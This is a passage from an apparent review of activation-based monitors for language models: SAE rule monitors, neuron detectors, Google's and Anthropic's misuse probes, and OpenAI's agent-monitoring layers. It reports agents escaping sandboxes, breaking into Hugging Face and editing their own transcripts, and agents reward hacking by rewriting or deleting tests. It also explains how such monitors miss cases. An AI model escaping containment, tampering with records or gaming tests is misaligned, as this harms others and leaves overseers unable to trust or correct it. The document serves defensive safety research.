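One rule predicts an HR ticket if either of two features is active at the last token. The first is a layer-9 feature described as "instances of employment discrimination and related legal terms", and the second is a layer-41 feature. The rule was right on 72.7% of test tickets, compared with 62.0% for an SAE probe and 70.8% for the best probe on raw activations.

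Spanioli and David ran GateWatch on Gemma-2-9B, using 24 of the datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The GateWatch rows in the table show results for rules that Search built with at most five gates. With access to all layers and tokens, these rules used an average of 3.8 features and 3.5 gates.

| Monitor | Activations it can use | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five raw-activation probes | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
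| SAE probe with 16,384 available features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

GateWatch scored 1.17 percentage points below the SAE probe, a difference that was not statistically significant, and matched or beat it on 10 of the 24 tasks. It scored 3.35 points below the best raw-activation probe, even though GateWatch could use every layer and token while the raw probe could use only one position. With the same restricted access, GateWatch was 7.64 points behind the SAE probe and 9.82 behind the raw one. A raw probe with access to every token would probably have done better, as it did in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiment, so the 3.35-point gap may understate how much performance is lost by using readable features.

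The logic itself doesn't seem to reduce accuracy, since ordinary classifiers restricted to the same few features scored between 80.4% and 80.6%. The loss comes from using so few features and from choosing them one at a time. For example, if a case is positive when exactly one of two features is active, and each is active in half of all cases, neither feature predicts the answer on its own. Both score zero in the ranking and the software discards them, even though an XOR gate could combine them to classify every case correctly.

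GateWatch did best where the answer depends on which concepts appear in a text. On 13 such tasks, including sentiment and spam, it beat the SAE probe by an average of 2.57 points. On 11 tasks that depend on relationships, such as whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 5.58 points behind. Many things a developer wants to monitor are relationships. For example, whether an agent has exceeded its authority depends on how its action compares with its instructions, so the same action can be fine in one case and forbidden in another.

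Some of the wins are also weaker than they look. One of the ten was on AI-generated text, where 98.8% of the test examples belonged to one class. GateWatch scored 98.84%, which a rule that always chose that class could match.

A rule that outputs only yes or no is also less suitable for monitoring because it has no threshold for an operator to raise. If a linear probe raises too many false alarms, the operator can require a higher score, whereas GateWatch's developer has to find a different rule. A monitor with 80% accuracy and the same error rate on both classes would flag a fifth of all harmless cases.

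### Running a thousand rules at once

GateWatch takes little compute because it calculates only the features that appear in a rule. An average rule needs about 14,000 multiplications per token and 26 kilobytes of memory, while a full SAE at one layer needs 59 million multiplications per token. GateWatch computes each feature once for all the rules that use it.

The system kept 97–98% of its normal throughput with 1,000 monitors running alongside the model on one A100 GPU. At most 48 of these monitors were real rules. The rest were synthetic copies with different features, so the test measured speed, not accuracy. SAE probes that used every layer and token reduced throughput to 66% of normal, even though they computed only the features they needed.

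But linear probes on raw activations kept 95–96% in the same system, as long as the software processed each layer as it ran instead of storing the activations for later. Their weights took up about ten times as much memory as the rules, but still under 300 megabytes for all 1,000. Compute is therefore a weak reason to prefer GateWatch to linear probes, and the case for GateWatch depends mainly on what people can learn from the rules.

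### Shortcuts that readable features expose

If a monitor is readable, a developer can see when it has learned the wrong thing. Spanioli and David say their rules reveal shortcuts in datasets, but don't give an example. Their fake news result may be one. A rule with at most five gates classified all 2,095 test articles correctly, which it could hardly have done by judging whether the news was true. The real and fake articles probably differ in some consistent detail, such as format or source.

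The two 2025 studies traced specific shortcuts. When Smith and colleagues looked for features that separated harmful from harmless training prompts, one of the best responded to question marks. They checked the data and found that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions. Wang and colleagues' probe may have learned the reverse, since its harmful training prompts were questions. Smith and colleagues removed several formatting differences before their main tests. This probably helped the linear probe too, so its excellent score is partly due to the SAE.

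Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar problem in a dataset of human and AI-written text. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mostly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI-written examples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. A monitor trained on this dataset could have scored well in testing and then misclassified human text that ended in a full stop.

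Kantamneni and colleagues also found this shortcut without SAE features. They ran their logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that its highest scores were also on punctuation. A developer who uses raw-activation probes in production can make the same check. SAE features are more convenient because public databases already contain descriptions and example texts for many of them. The features can also separate patterns that a single probe score would mix.

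### Single neurons as detectors

SAEs take a lot of training, and each new model needs its own. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which came out of the Anthropic Fellows programme, tested whether a model's own MLP neurons could do the job instead. When a neuron is active, it adds

a × w

to the residual stream, where a is its activation on the current token and w is a vector that never changes. People can therefore describe a neuron in two ways, by the texts that make a large and by the concept that w adds.

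To build a detector, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search picks neurons for a topic, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and a lens that translates w into readable concepts. This requires no labelled examples. In open-weight models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

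A monitor built from readable neurons could be useful when a new kind of misuse appears and nobody has collected examples of it. The model calculates its neurons' activations anyway, so the monitor would need almost no extra compute. This method can shorten the search for a detector, but an operator would still need labelled cases to choose a threshold and measure the false positive rate.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at the same time, doing so in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is their answer to the usual objection that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

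A neuron that adds one concept at a time can still cause false alarms, because the same concept turns up in unrelated contexts. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the Gospel writer. A monitor that used this neuron to detect hacking could also flag questions about the Bible. Using several neurons together should reduce this problem, but it makes the monitor's rule longer and harder to read.

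Larger models may also be harder to account for neuron by neuron. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured, for 23 open models, how many neurons had to stay active on each token to leave the model's predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, with the largest Gemma 3 model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. An investigator who wants to know everything that contributed to an output has to account for these neurons, although a detector can ignore most of them.

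### Detecting reward hacking during generation

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the score's designers didn't intend, for example by filling an answer with phrases that a grader rewards. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used SAEs to look for it while a model was still writing. They fine-tuned three models on different mixtures of ordinary instructions and School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit their grading criteria.

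The monitor learned only from the two extremes, a version of each model trained on no reward hacking and a version trained on nothing else. For token t and layer l, it computes

p = σ(w · PCA(SAE(h)) + b)

after standardising the SAE's output. Here h is the residual stream, and PCA (principal component analysis) compresses the features into the combinations that vary most. The monitor averages p over the tokens of the reasoning or answer, then over the layers, and flags the output if the result is at least 0.5. The table gives F1 scores for direct answers, with GPT-4o's judgment of each answer as the reference.

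| Share of reward hacking in fine-tuning data | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The monitor wasn't trained on the four intermediate versions, so it generalised to some extent. But F1 can be high because hacks are common. If a share q of the answers are hacks, a monitor that flags every answer has an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which is 0.89 when q is 80%. Without q, we can't tell from the scores how well the monitor separates hacks from honest answers.

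The monitor may also have partly learned to recognise the fine-tuning itself, because its training labels recorded which version of the model had produced the activations rather than whether a particular answer was a hack. Such a monitor would still help a developer check whether an update has damaged a model, but it wouldn't show which answers to block.

The monitor also loses most of the readability that an SAE offers, because each principal component blends many features and a high score can't be traced to a single feature with a description. The main experiments didn't include a probe on the raw activations, so they don't show whether the SAE helped at all. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a later attempt to catch reward hacking in real time, using probes trained on an internal signal that accompanies it.

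In Llama, the score was high early in the reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. An operator could therefore stop Llama early but might have to wait for most of Qwen's reasoning. Averaging the score over the whole text would dilute the signal in both models. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the score for some of the lightly contaminated versions, especially of Llama and Falcon, but not for the clean ones.

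### What a feature's label explains

Suppose GateWatch's HR rule wrongly sends human resources an IT ticket about a user who can't open a file on workplace discrimination. A reviewer can see that the layer-9 feature was active and the other feature wasn't. An engineer can then collect similar tickets and look for a better rule. In a linear probe, the same mistake would result from the combined effect of thousands of weights.

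Kantamneni and colleagues tried to repair eight-feature SAE probes that did badly on altered inputs. They asked a language model to rank the features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the feature ranked most relevant raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but they concluded that a third task needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop caused by the altered inputs, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

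On one task, recognising sentences that mention a living room, the best feature's label was too broad. The feature was described as "mentions of living rooms", but its AUROC was 0.99 on English text and only 0.64 on French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. A reviewer who trusted the label would expect the monitor to work in both languages.

Other labels are wrong, because the language models that usually write them can misread the pattern. A feature that identified Italian subjects with an AUROC of 0.989 had a label about the names of researchers and scientific authors. If the feature caused a false alarm on a risotto recipe, its label would confuse the reviewer.

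Some GateWatch rules explain little because their feature labels don't fit the task. One rule for QNLI, a dataset about whether a sentence answers a question, combined five features whose labels concerned scientific calculations, intellectual property, social activism, emergencies and punctuation. A reader can see every gate in the rule but can't tell why it should work. The labels may be wrong, or the features may respond to quirks of the dataset. Spanioli and David acknowledge that labels can be vague or mistaken, and they haven't tested whether people understand these rules better than a list of a linear probe's largest weights.

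Even an accurate label may describe only when a feature is active, not what the model does with it. The automated description of the neuron that adds "John" doesn't mention John, because it summarises only the texts that activate the neuron. GateWatch's rule and its inputs fully explain why the monitor raised an alarm, but not why the model produced the output, which may have depended on entirely different features.

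You have to intervene on a feature to find out what the model uses it for. When Zhao and colleagues switched off a multiplication feature, for example, the model added instead. There is some evidence of this kind for Shone and Dunlap's neurons, since adding their output vectors steered models about as well as trained steering methods did. A developer could run the same check on the handful of features in a GateWatch rule before deployment. If intervening on a feature changes the model's behaviour in the way its label suggests, a reviewer would have much better evidence about the cause of an alarm. If the behaviour doesn't change, the feature could still be a good detector, but its label shouldn't go into the incident report as an explanation.

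## Probes that screen user requests at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both screen live traffic with probes on raw activations. These probes don't rely on a global statistic or a known circuit. Each company published an account of its system in January 2026 and tested the probe as a first stage that selects requests for a slower language model to check.

### Short training prompts and very long requests

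In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are difficult to detect because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The probes read activations at one layer, halfway through the model. The 3,175 training prompts were nearly all short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens.

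The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the activation at token j, and n is the number of tokens. This probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

Suppose, for example, that every token in a harmful request scores 5, every other token scores −1, and the monitor flags any prompt with an average score above 0. A 100-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens averages 0.2, so the monitor flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear in a 10,000-token prompt, the average falls to −0.99 and the monitor misses them, although the maximum score is still 5.

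Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores 5 by accident, a harmless 100-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, while a harmless 900,000-token prompt is almost certain to cause one. Two of the probes that took a maximum over single tokens flagged 44% and 82% of long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests combines the two approaches. It averages over each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest window. In the invented example, a stray 5 among nine tokens at −1 averages −0.4 and causes no alarm, but ten harmful tokens in a row average 5. The real probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, and it uses a weighted average:

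score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summed over the ten tokens ending at t

The value vⱼ is the token's score, and αⱼ is a learned weight that depends on the token's activation. The probe has ten heads, each with its own set of weights and values.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
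|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum | 1.88% | 17.5% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% | 2.38% |
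| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 2.04% |

The last column combines these error rates with those from four other test sets, and it gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. (The paper gives missed attacks a tenth of that weight, but its published totals match a twenty-fifth.)

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much, because their activations don't fit in the memory of the chips used for training. Changing how the probe combines its token scores gave most of the benefit without that expense. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the best versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs and also arrived at taking a maximum. On public datasets where the training and test prompts came from the same source, however, the attention probe's weighted average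 did slightly better than a maximum.

The selected probe's false positive rate is too high for it to block requests by itself. If 100 in a million requests were short attacks, it would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 80 would be correct. In automated red teaming, where a model searches for prompts that get past the monitor, the probe missed 42.5% of the attacks and Flash missed 20.7%.

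### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the probe for easy cases and a language model for the rest. The system allows a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends anything in between to Flash, whose answer replaces the probe's.

The best cascade made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars overlap widely. Sending more prompts to Flash than this increased the error, because the probe is right about some prompts that Flash gets wrong. Kramár and colleagues say in one place that the best setting sends 8% of prompts to Flash, and in another that it sends about 3%. They also describe a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The probe costs over 10,000 times less than Flash, so on any of these figures the cascade costs less than a tenth as much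 as using Flash on every prompt.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes to detect cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment. However, the error rates above come from test sets, and live traffic may contain a different mix of prompts.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models trained to recognise forbidden content, using synthetic examples generated from a written set of rules. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) added a probe to this system to stop Claude from giving detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google's probes read only the prompt, whereas Anthropic's also reads the reply as Claude writes it, so the system can stop a reply partway through.

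The probe is linear but reads every layer at once. If ψₜ is the list of all layers' activations at token t, the token's score is zₜ = W · ψₜ + b. During training, the software smooths the scores by averaging the latest 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

The smoothing keeps a single odd token from causing an alarm. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human red-teamers, the probe missed about 1.4% of attacks when it used all the layers. Probes that used fewer layers did worse.

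Training such a probe is awkward because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful reply may begin with a paragraph that could equally well begin a harmless one. Ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as harmful whenever the exchange ends badly. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss:

L = Σ wₜ · CE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)),  wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ)

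The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label y. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest where the probe's predicted probability of harm is highest.

For example, three smoothed scores of −3, −3 and 2 (again invented) get weights of 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. If the exchange is harmful, the unweighted average loss is 2.07, almost all of it from the first two tokens. The weighted loss is 0.17, so training does little to raise the scores of a harmless opening. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the weighting increases the loss from 0.74 to 2.10. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse at catching attacks.

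In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window so that the software needs to store only one number between tokens. An alarm at any point stops the reply, so the outcome depends on the highest smoothed score, much as it depends on the highest-scoring window in Google's selected probe.

Smoothing a probe's scores only at run time may not prevent false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained a linear probe in the ordinary way and used the highest moving average of its scores. This missed only 1.7% of long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic's training loss may prevent this, but the tests on recorded exchanges used at most 20,000 tokens of each, so they don't show how the probe would behave on a million tokens.

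### Combining the probe with a text classifier

The second stage is a text classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Cunningham and colleagues first tested the probe and the Haiku classifier separately, with each set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real conversations. The probe caught almost as many attacks as the Haiku classifier, and more than a text classifier about a third of Haiku's size. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

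Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped much less. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than the two text classifiers did, so their mistakes overlapped less. This may be because the probe reads activations, or because it drew on Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than either text classifier. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

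In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those above a threshold. The system then combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the text classifier's is −4, the combined score is −0.7, so a confident text classifier can outweigh the probe. Google's cascade can flag a prompt on the probe's score alone, but Anthropic's always runs the text classifier before flagging one.

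Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three that used only text classifiers. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Compute, relative to previous generation | Red-teaming attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
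| Previous generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading prompt and reply together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in compute. The final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that reads prompt and reply together, and the paper estimates its total overhead at roughly 1% for a model such as Claude Opus 4. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter text classifier needs about 8 billion.

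The refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the second stage cleared more than 99% of those, so the whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic. Blocking every exchange the probe escalated would have made the product almost unusable.

Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. But in the table, the rate is only about a third lower than that of Anthropic's own reconstruction of the previous generation, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one.

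The robustness result is also good but uncertain. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the cascade of text classifiers. With only one discovery, the 95% confidence interval for the final system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028. No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The evidence suggests that adding the probe saved a great deal of compute without an obvious loss of robustness, but it doesn't establish that the final system is more robust than the earlier cascade.

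### Whether activations reveal more than the text

Neither company's results show that a probe alone is more accurate than a good language model that reads the text. Gemini Flash had a lower weighted error than Google's selected probe, and Anthropic's Haiku classifier slightly outperformed the company's probe. Google's probe did outperform a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a weighted error of 2.64% compared with 3.71%.

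Results on other tasks depend heavily on which text-based method the researchers chose for comparison. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) used activations to find answers that would mislead a language model acting as a judge. Its detectors clearly beat GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model that, unlike the detectors, was not trained for the task. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) trained probes to track whether an agent's files were locked. The probes had no clear advantage over a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and a program that replayed the visible commands recovered every file's state exactly. Using activations may be inefficient when the text contains all the necessary information.

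*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more controlled test of what activations add. In the main experiment, four models judged who was at fault in a personal dispute after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to determine whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The monitor was a small trained adapter that switched on after the model had answered and could use everything the model had computed up to that point.

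Oldfield and colleagues then trained similar monitors that had no access to the original computation. Instead, they ran the model again on a paraphrase of the conversation, on the same words in a different format, or on the same conversation with an added system prompt. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the four models.

| What the monitor could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original computation | 0.96–0.98 |
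| Same words, different format | 0.95–0.97 |
| Same conversation, added system prompt | 0.95–0.97 |
| Paraphrase | 0.87–0.91 |
| Only the gap in log-probability between the two possible answers | 0.92–0.96 |

The original computation helped consistently but added at most 0.014 to the AUROC of the best alternative. The benefit was often larger for conversations where paraphrasing changed whether the hint had affected the answer. The log-probability gap was a much less reliable signal in those conversations.

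This experiment shows that a monitor without the original run's activations can do nearly as well by replaying the text through the same model. It doesn't compare a probe with a separate text reader, because all the monitors used activations from that model. The original activations probably add even less when the question is whether a request is harmful, since the monitor can read the request itself. For screening user requests, the main reasons to use a probe are that it takes almost no compute and that its errors differ from a text classifier's.

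### What a false alarm can teach a developer

When a probe flags a harmless request, a developer can see where in the text the score rose, because the software computes it token by token. In Google's selected probe, the highest-scoring window is ten tokens long. If those tokens name a well-known software flaw in a student's question, that phrase may have raised the score. The developer can't be sure, because a token's activation also carries information from earlier tokens, but can test the explanation by rewording the phrase and running the probe again.

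Wang and colleagues found that wording is a common cause, but spelling mistakes can also matter. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that a typo causes a sharp change in the activations at one token, and that the change fades within a few tokens. It cites an estimate that over 40% of real prompts contain typos or grammatical errors. Typos probably affect a monitor that takes the maximum over single tokens more than one that averages over ten or sixteen tokens.

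But the probe doesn't show why those activations looked harmful. A linear probe's score is a sum, so an engineer can calculate how much each layer contributed, but not what each contribution represents. A probe restricted to features that people can interpret would help explain the score, but it would usually be less accurate.

False alarms are also useful as training data. Cybersecurity experts prepared a set of hard negatives for Google's probes, including questions about how past data breaches happened. The selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of the test examples in this set, about half Flash's rate. In Anthropic's cascade, every exchange that the probe escalates and the text classifier then clears is a possible false alarm, which gives developers a steady supply of candidates for training data. Someone still has to check them, because the text classifier may be the one that is wrong.

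### When the model changes

Replacing the guarded model can break a probe, but it doesn't change how a text classifier reads a given conversation.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small models and applied them unchanged to updated versions. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Retraining the probes on the new activations typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, so the activations still contained the information the probes needed.

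Duan also tried a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through both versions of the model and learns a map from the new activations to the old ones, so the old probe can be used on the new model. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but the standard was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

An update to the model can make a probe's threshold badly wrong even when AUROC is unaffected. If the update adds 2 to every score, the ranking of harmful and harmless prompts stays the same, but many more harmless prompts cross the old threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this in 18 tests on public models, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while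 AUROC fell by less than 0.01. An update can also make the probe miss more harmful prompts, which is harder for an operator to notice. Between one version of Mistral's instruction-tuned model and the next, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, again with hardly any change in AUROC.

A developer can correct the false positive rate by scoring about 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold. In the nine tests for which Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the rate back to within about 4% of its target. Mapping the activations, as Duan did, often left the rate off by a factor of more than 1.5, so a developer who uses that repair should also reset the threshold.

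Retraining a probe also takes few resources once a labelled dataset exists. For a probe like Google's, the developer runs the 3,175 training prompts through the new model and fits a small network to the activations. The labels remain valid because they describe the prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the best, and they recommend saving the activations to disk so that developers can test new designs quickly. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training, because a probe that reads every layer requires moving far more data. In a system like Anthropic's, the developer also has to check the escalation threshold and the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which depend on the scale of the probe's scores.

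Testing the new probe takes much more effort than training it. Google's test set included about 33,000 short harmless prompts, roughly ten times as many as in the whole training set. Developers can score these automatically, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that automated tests can't replace regular red-teaming by people. Red-teaming their final system took an estimated 1,736 hours.

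## How OpenAI and Anthropic watch their own agents

The probes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic screen requests for misuse, in which a person seeks help with something harmful. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that neither system addresses misalignment, in which the model does something its developers didn't intend. Misalignment is harder to monitor than misuse. A monitor can read a harmful request in the prompt before the model answers, but an agent can go wrong hours into an innocent task, in a way nobody has collected examples of, and it may tamper with the records its developers rely on.

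In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that METR found the agents had researched ways to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had done so to parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes it found were all small, but METR couldn't rule out having missed more skilful ones.

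Henry concludes that developers should also read the model's activations, which nobody did in this case, as far as the published reports show. The incident is weak evidence for this conclusion, because a text monitor would apparently have been enough if it had been running. OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitor it had deployed by the time of its report would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Reading activations becomes more important if later agents get better at editing what a text monitor reads.

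### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes a system with four automated layers that covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Layer 0 is a set of activation probes. According to *Rogue AI agents*, these inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and escalate anything concerning. Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's work, layer 2 is an agent that investigates it, and layer 3 is an automated investigation, after which people respond.

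Running probes first makes sense because they need much less compute than a reviewing model. METR's investigation gives an idea of what the later stages cost. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI usage to analyse about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, or some $300 per transcript. Goodfire mentions that a recent Anthropic investigation involved 481 million transcripts, which would cost about $150 billion at METR's price. Most of those transcripts were surely much shorter than METR's, which often ran to millions of tokens, but no company could afford to examine all of its traffic so closely.

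An invented example shows what a cascade of this kind saves and loses. Suppose that 100 of a million agent runs go wrong, and that each of the four layers passes on 90% of the bad runs it sees and 5% of the good ones. The probes then pass on about 50,000 good runs, the reviewer 2,500, the investigating agent 125 and the last layer six. People receive those six along with 66 bad runs, so nearly all their alarms are correct. But a third of the bad runs have disappeared on the way, and ten of them never got past the probes to a layer that might have recognised them. (The example assumes that the layers make independent errors and that each sees only what the previous one escalates.)

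OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour over the previous six months. Nobody can tell from such cases how many others the monitors missed. OpenAI had the same difficulty with an earlier system, in which a language model watched its internal coding agents, according to AiNews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*. IT Brief UK reports that only interactions that looked problematic went to people, and that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure how often the system missed misbehaviour in open-ended traffic.

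OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming to look for cases the October system misses. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Audits are better for finding unfamiliar failures in ordinary work, but they take a lot of reading. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, an auditor has to examine about 30,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

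### Probes for reward hacking in agents

A probe needs labelled examples, and reward hacking is one of the easier kinds of misbehaviour to collect. Goodfire ran three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs. The models recognised an evaluation, reasoned about hidden tests or copied a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem themselves. Only the last of these is plainly misbehaviour, so the rates may exaggerate the problem.

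Goodfire's researchers looked for an internal signal by using simple synthetic code examples and taking the difference between average activations as a direction. They then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. One was about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and another was about a program that hid information in its images to cheat. This suggests that the direction represents the idea of gaming a measure. Because it also responds to text about cheating, an agent might set off the probe just by reading an article on the subject.

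Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reports that its probes catch hacks missed by language models that read the chain of thought, and that the probes work well outside their training data. A developer would still need to know the false positive rate on honest runs, because when 96% of runs contain a hack, about 96% of the runs a monitor flags at random will contain one.

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared honest and cheating runs on the same programming problem, so its monitor could not score well just by recognising problems that invite cheating. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had up to three turns to solve each problem and received the test results between turns. In one version of the task, it could also rewrite the tests. A language model then labelled finished runs using the code, the tests and the results. These labels recorded what the agent did in each run, whereas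 those of Wilhelm and colleagues recorded which version of a model had produced an answer.

The monitors' performance depended heavily on whether their training labels marked successful cheating or any attempt to cheat. For example, an agent that deletes a test its code fails has attempted to cheat, but it hasn't succeeded if another test still fails. Monitors trained to detect successful cheating did so with AUROCs between 0.882 and 0.987 on problems with editable tests. On attempts in general, they scored only 0.133 to 0.650, which means some generally gave attempted cheating lower suspicion scores than honest work. Monitors trained to detect attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. A developer who labels only the incidents that did damage could therefore end up with a monitor that misses failed attempts, which are often the best warning.

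The main activation monitor scores each token using two layers of the model and averages the eight highest scores. Like the method in Google's selected probe, this is a compromise between an average and a maximum. Jiang and colleagues also built a combined monitor, which adds 22 simple features of the finished code and tests. These describe the structure of the code and whether it contains inputs or outputs copied from the visible tests. The combined monitor reached an AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds.

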